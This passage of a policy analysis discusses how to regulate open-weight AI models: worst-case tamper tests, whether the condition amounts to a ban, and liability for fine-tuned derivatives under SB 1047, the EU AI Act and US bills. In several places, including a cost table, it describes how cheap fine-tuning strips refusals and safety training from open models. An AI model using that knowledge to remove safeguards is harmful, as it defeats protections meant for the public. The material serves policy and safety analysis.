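If the regulator wanted five years of protection, removing the safeguards would have to cost $3.2 million on the day of release if that cost halved each year, or $10 billion if it fell tenfold each year. The second figure is unrealistic because training another model from scratch would be cheaper. Over a long enough period, an open model can pass only if it starts far below the capability limit, however well it resists tampering.

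A hosted model can have a much shorter safety margin, since the regulator can retest it every few months and suspend permission. For an open model, the regulator has only one useful decision to make, and that decision has to allow for future costs. The regulator could aim for two years of protection instead of five if it expects defences such as software repairs to improve within two years.

The test also needs a separate team, since a developer that wants permission has a reason to fine-tune its model badly. Small changes to the settings can change the results, which is why Hossain and colleagues tried so many settings. The regulator could require the team to report the highest capability it reached at several levels of spending. It could then distinguish a model that stayed safe at $1 million but became dangerous at $1.1 million from one that barely changed as spending rose.

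### Whether the condition amounts to a ban

This argument became prominent in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American ones. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opposed prohibiting open weights and warned against "premature restrictions". More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by early August. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Anthropic was the most prominent company that hadn't signed.

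In a statement, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei opposed a ban on open weights but supported mandatory pre-release safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

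The argument for calling the condition a ban is that only companies that kept their weights private could sell the most capable models, even though the law would apply the same test to every model. A hosted model with dangerous capabilities can pass because classifiers and monitoring restrict their use, but an open model with the same capabilities will fail because it has no safeguard known to survive a determined attacker.

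This is largely right for models above the capability limit but wrong for weaker ones, since a model such as gpt-oss could pass a demanding test. But as open models improve, more of them will reach the limit. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level, and said that continuing to release them safely would probably require new methods. If open models stay four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, a fixed cyber limit could start to restrict them within a year of the first closed model crossing it. A legislature that adopts the condition should admit that it is banning the open release of some models, and defend that choice on the evidence about harm.

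### Staged release and models already public

Developers could avoid an all-or-nothing decision by releasing a model in stages. They might offer it as a hosted service first, then let approved researchers download it, and publish it only if no serious misuse appeared. During the first stage, developers could learn what people try to do with the model, and defenders could prepare.

Casper and colleagues describe some technical options between open and closed release. A developer could publish part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, so that users need both. This slows the model down, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing part. The developer could also tie a model to particular secure chips, though these would be expensive for smaller organisations. Encrypted models that run only on inputs the developer has approved are practical only if they are a tiny fraction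 of the size of frontier models.

Staged release gives the regulator better evidence, but the last stage is irreversible. The middle stage can fail too, as it did when Meta's LLaMA leaked. Six months without an incident would also be weak evidence that a public release would be safe if attackers had stayed away because the developer was watching.

The regulator could also compare the model with open models that are already public. Nobody can withdraw those, so refusing permission for a similar one may prevent little harm. For a fair comparison, the regulator would have to fine-tune the older models with the same budget. It would still need an absolute limit because, as Wallace and colleagues warned, small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases.

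### Research, competition and defence

The open letter argues that businesses, universities and public institutions can adapt open models without training their own or depending on one supplier. Outsiders can also examine the models for weaknesses. DeepSeek R1 has already let independent safety researchers study a model close to the frontier, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could test the effects of filtering.

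A capability limit would leave much of this work unaffected, because many experiments need only a moderately capable model. It would do more harm to research on problems that appear only in the strongest models. A law could reduce that harm by giving independent researchers supervised access to those models' weights, but they would then need permission, which they don't need with open models.

Supporters and critics also disagree about whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. The letter says that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. This is a strong argument in cybersecurity, where a defender can find a flaw and repair it quickly. Amodei doubts that it applies to biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. This difference suggests setting a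 lower limit for biology than for cybersecurity.

The last difficulty is that most of the leading open models are Chinese. An American law could stop American developers from publishing a model and American companies from hosting a foreign one, but criminals could still download the foreign model elsewhere. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping endorsed openness in a July speech but also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

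Without such cooperation, the United States could refuse permission to an American developer, and a Chinese company could publish an equally dangerous model a few months later. Those months would still be useful for repairing software but far too short to prepare for a new pathogen.

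## Who answers for a fine-tuned derivative

Suppose a developer passes the test for an open-weight model and publishes the weights. A small software company downloads them and fine-tunes the model until it stops refusing questions about chemistry. A cloud company then runs this derivative (a model made by altering another) for paying customers, and one of them uses it to plan an attack.

The developer's permission covers the file it published, and whether it also covers the derivative depends on how the model was tested. If testers only measured how often the published model refused dangerous requests, their results don't apply to the derivative, because the small company has removed the refusals. If they also tried to make the model dangerous within a stated budget, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the derivative may be no worse than a version the regulator has already considered. The cloud company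 could screen its customers' requests, but the developer's permission to publish puts no duty on strangers who later run the model. The customer is probably breaking criminal law, but police may not learn of the plan until after the attack.

### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have left most of the responsibility with the original developer. It would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned one of these would have become the developer of a new model, with its own duties, only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

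Below that line, the first developer had to plan for what other people might do with its model. It could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Its safety protocol had to describe how its tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. It also had to take reasonable care that people could trace a derivative's actions back to it. The bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies and derivatives they controlled.

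In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, Mowshowitz defended an earlier version of SB 1047 against a critic's claim that it would outlaw open models. Mowshowitz replied that most open models are derivatives, and that their makers would have had no duties under the bill because Meta, for example, would have been responsible for the safety of a model built on Llama. The later *Guide to SB 1047* similarly said that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning could ignore nearly all of the bill. This was good for small modifiers but worrying for companies like Meta, which would have had to anticipate what thousands of strangers might do with their models. However, these companies would have owed only reasonable care and would not have had to prevent every harm.

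The bill's definition of a derivative covered copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, this left out fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less, which is the kind most people do. The omission was probably a drafting mistake, since the definition did include unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The first developer would still have had to consider cheap fine-tuning, because its duty to test for later modifications applied regardless of what they cost.

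### Europe's one-third line

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on a model's "provider" but doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes one. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

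Above the threshold, a modifier mostly has to document the modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new version's risks. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including someone cheaply removing its safeguards.

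The Commission's general standard and its computing threshold can conflict. Removing the refusals from a dangerous model might greatly increase its systemic risk while using almost no computing. Since the threshold is only indicative and the guidelines aren't binding, the Commission could perhaps still treat the small software company as a provider. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed the one-third threshold, and that most fine-tuning will fall below it.

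The compute threshold applies only to parties other than the original provider. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a model that its original provider later fine-tunes still counts as the same model, however much compute the fine-tuning takes. If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the provider's service, the guidelines suggest looking at who controls the weights, so the provider may remain responsible for the result.

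### China and the bills in Congress

In China, an app that calls a filed model directly needs only a local registration. A company that fine-tunes the weights is no longer using the model that officials reviewed, so the rule's logic implies that it would need a full filing. This test doesn't require a compute threshold, but it could treat a trivial adjustment like a new model. The warning to the company in Jiangsu showed that a company using another developer's model still bears some responsibility.

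The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires a new public report when a developer makes a "substantial modification". Despite the name, this means a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it. The text is therefore clear about the first step in the example, when the developer publishes, but much less clear about the second.

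The computing counted towards the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes the original training run and any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which can be read in two ways. If the small software company inherits the original total, a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning makes it a frontier developer, which must publish a report or risk fines of up to $1 million a day. If it counts only its own computing, it has no duties. The second reading fits the sponsors' wish for narrow coverage, but it would also put the company beyond the reach of emergency orders, because these restrict what a frontier developer does with a model, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan.

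One objection to the SAFE AI Act is that it would make developers liable for versions that other people fine-tune. The sponsors released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, but they don't mention fine-tuned versions. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs didn't mention them either when it announced the outline in November. The objection therefore depends on whether a derivative still counts as the first developer's model, and on whose intention matters. If a customer deliberately uses the derivative for an attack, the model has done what its user intended, and a rule about unintended actions may not apply.

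Congress and the EU are still debating liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation and the difficulty of dividing responsibility between developers and the companies that build on their models.

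### What fifty dollars can change

A dangerous modification can use far less compute than the Californian and European thresholds, as the following example shows. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 60 trillion tokens would need about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour. The table compares three ways of modifying this model. The second uses as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to try to teach their filtered models biology.

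| Modification | Extra training text | Operations | Rough computing cost | California's line | Europe's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | 10 million tokens | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | $50 | 1.25 million times too small | 2 million times too small |
| Teaching missing biology | 300 million tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,500 | About 42,000 times too small | About 67,000 times too small |
| Adding dozens of languages | 25 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁵ | $125 million | Above | Above |

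The first two modifications could make the model more dangerous but fall far below both thresholds, while the third crosses both and is probably harmless. The amounts of text are assumptions, but someone could use 1,000 times as much to remove refusals and still stay far below either threshold.

The Commission had a good reason to make the threshold relative. Training a larger model on the same amount of new text takes more computing, so a fixed threshold would be stricter for people who modify large models than for those who modify small ones. But making the threshold relative doesn't make computing a better measure of danger. The fallback figures also make the limit depend, oddly, on what the modifier knows. In this example, a modifier who knows how much computing the original model took can spend about $100 million before becoming a provider. If the first developer keeps that figure secret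 and the modifier can't estimate it, the limit falls to about $7 million.

Compute thresholds identify companies with enough money and staff to carry out a serious assessment, and a modifier can check whether it will cross the threshold before it starts. These are good reasons to use compute to decide who must file paperwork, but compute is a poor way to find the riskiest derivatives. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach its threshold and says its approach may change.

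### Behaviour, purpose or a new test

A regulator could instead compare the derivative's behaviour with the original's. For example, the modifier might need new permission if the derivative scored much higher on a secret test of dangerous biology. This rule would cover the $1,500 modification but not the translation project. Refusals would be a less useful measure because people often weaken them by accident. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own records could lose its permission without knowing why.

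A law could also draw the line by the modifier's purpose, forbidding people to publish a version they had altered in order to remove its safeguards. This would not affect the hospital. But safety researchers also remove refusals, as Wallace and colleagues did to test gpt-oss, and someone with worse motives can claim to be writing crime fiction. Purpose seems more useful for deciding whom to punish afterwards than for deciding which models people may publish.

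Retesting every derivative would be the most reliable approach, but full audits would require too many people. If 24 full audits a year take 140 people, as estimated earlier, 1,000 would take nearly 6,000. Thousands of text models without refusals already exist, and harmless adaptations are presumably much more common. Only automated tests could cover so many, with people examining the few that scored badly.

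The attack budget from the first developer's test is a better dividing line. If testers spent $1 million trying to make the model dangerous and failed, the permission could cover modifications on a similar scale. Anyone who spent more, or trained the model on specialist data the testers lacked, would need a new test. In the worked example, $1 million buys about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the European threshold. The hospital would not have to do anything, but the biology start-up METR was worried about would probably need its own permission.

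Under this arrangement, removing a model's refusals would also matter much less. A model that passed a worst-case test stayed below the danger limit even after testers removed its refusals, so someone else removing them should add little risk. The test could still be wrong, and modification gets cheaper every year, so the protection that comes with passing should expire. Modifiers and hosts could then no longer rely on the old result, though expiry wouldn't recall copies already released.

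### Tracing a model to its parent

Each of these rules requires someone to establish which model a derivative came from. Uploaders can name the parent model, and honest ones have little reason not to, but someone who has deliberately removed safeguards may leave the name out or give a false one.

Investigators who have both sets of weights can usually check whether one model was derived from the other. Ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a derivative stays much more similar to its parent than two separately trained models would be to each other. Someone careful can hide this similarity by reordering the model's internal units, which changes the file without changing the model's answers. Investigators can try to realign the units, but this takes more work, and further training makes it harder. Some people also combine the weights of several models, so a derivative can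 have more than one parent.

When a host keeps the derivative's weights private, investigators can see only its answers. Suppose unrelated models choose the same next word as the suspected parent on 20% of 50 strange prompts, and the derivative does so on 30 of them. If the prompts are independent, the chance of an unrelated model matching that often is less than one in a billion. But this result depends heavily on the 20% rate, which investigators would have to measure on many models, including ones trained on similar text. A developer could also train the parent model to give a secret response to a secret phrase, though someone who fine-tunes the model might train that response away.

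Distillation complicates this further because it trains a new model on the original's outputs, without needing its weights. The new model may behave like the original and share some of its dangerous capabilities, but it isn't a copy in SB 1047's sense. Similar answers therefore justify an investigation, but they are weak evidence that someone copied the weights.

SB 1047's tracing duty would have given developers a reason to work on making models traceable before release. It would have required only reasonable care, to the extent reasonably possible, which is sensible while a skilled modifier can still hide a model's origin.

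### What hosts could do

"Host" can mean a site that stores models for download or a company that runs them for customers. Under the European guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is its provider, rather than the repository. This protects sites that store huge numbers of files, much as other laws limit a website's responsibility for what its users post.

A storage site could still take on some modest duties. It could require uploaders to name the parent model and describe what they changed. If an uploader claimed there was no parent, the site could automatically compare the model's weights with those of the most capable open models. It could also test derivatives of those models for dangerous capabilities, and remove a derivative when a regulator gave reasons for removing it. Removal would make the model harder to find, but anyone who had already downloaded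 it could upload it elsewhere.

A company that runs models receives every request, so it can restore the safeguards that the developer lost by publishing the weights. A law could therefore require anyone who runs a highly capable model for the public to pass the same safeguard test as a developer that hosts its own model, whoever trained or modified it. In the opening example, the cloud company would need permission and could not defend itself by blaming the small software company. Classifiers have become cheap enough that this burden seems reasonable for large hosts, though small ones might need a shared service.

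This duty is hard to apply when customers rent chips and load their own software, because the cloud company may not know that they are running a model at all. Hedlin points out that some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device, which needs no host. Duties on hosts would mainly protect against people who lack the skill or equipment to run a large model themselves. That includes many of the novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, but not a well-funded criminal group.

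### Weights published abroad

If the parent model is Chinese, such as Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 or Qwen3.8, an American or European regulator may be unable to hold its original developer responsible.

EU law applies to providers wherever they are based. Those outside the EU must appoint a representative there before putting a model on the EU market, though some open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this requirement. If a foreign developer supplies a model outside the EU and a European company builds it into a product for sale there, the foreign developer is normally still the provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from distribution, the European company becomes the provider. Under these rules someone is always responsible, and the authorities can often find them. However, a small company may be given duties it can't fulfil, since it may know very little about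 how the developer trained the model.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For derivatives, the large companies that run models are a plausible chokepoint because, unlike an anonymous modifier, they have offices, bank accounts and customers to lose. A government could also forbid domestic hosts to run untested foreign models, although users could then turn to a host in another country.

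### Dividing the responsibility

Developers of open models object that they can't supervise strangers, and that they would stop publishing if they were liable for every derivative. Masnick reports that OpenAI and Google didn't initially sign the industry's July letter defending open weights, but did so within days of its release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour for open weights, meaning legal protection from liability for those who meet certain conditions.

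A safe harbour would work well with a worst-case test. A developer that honestly tested its model on the required budget and published the results would not be liable for what other people did within that budget until this protection expired. One that skipped the test would remain responsible for cheap modifications, which it could easily have foreseen. Safety advocates might object that victims of an attack would then have nobody to sue except a modifier with no money. A compulsory insurance fund, paid for by developers above a certain size, could compensate some victims, but it could not make up for the harm of a pandemic.

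Small modifiers have the strongest claim to an exemption. Most of them adapt models for ordinary work, and even a short safety assessment could cost more than the $50 they spent on fine-tuning. But an exemption based on size alone would also protect the company in the opening example. A better exemption would cover anyone who named the parent model and stayed within the budget used to test it. If the parent had never passed a worst-case test, a modifier who knowingly published a version without its safeguards should share responsibility with the original developer, however little the work cost.
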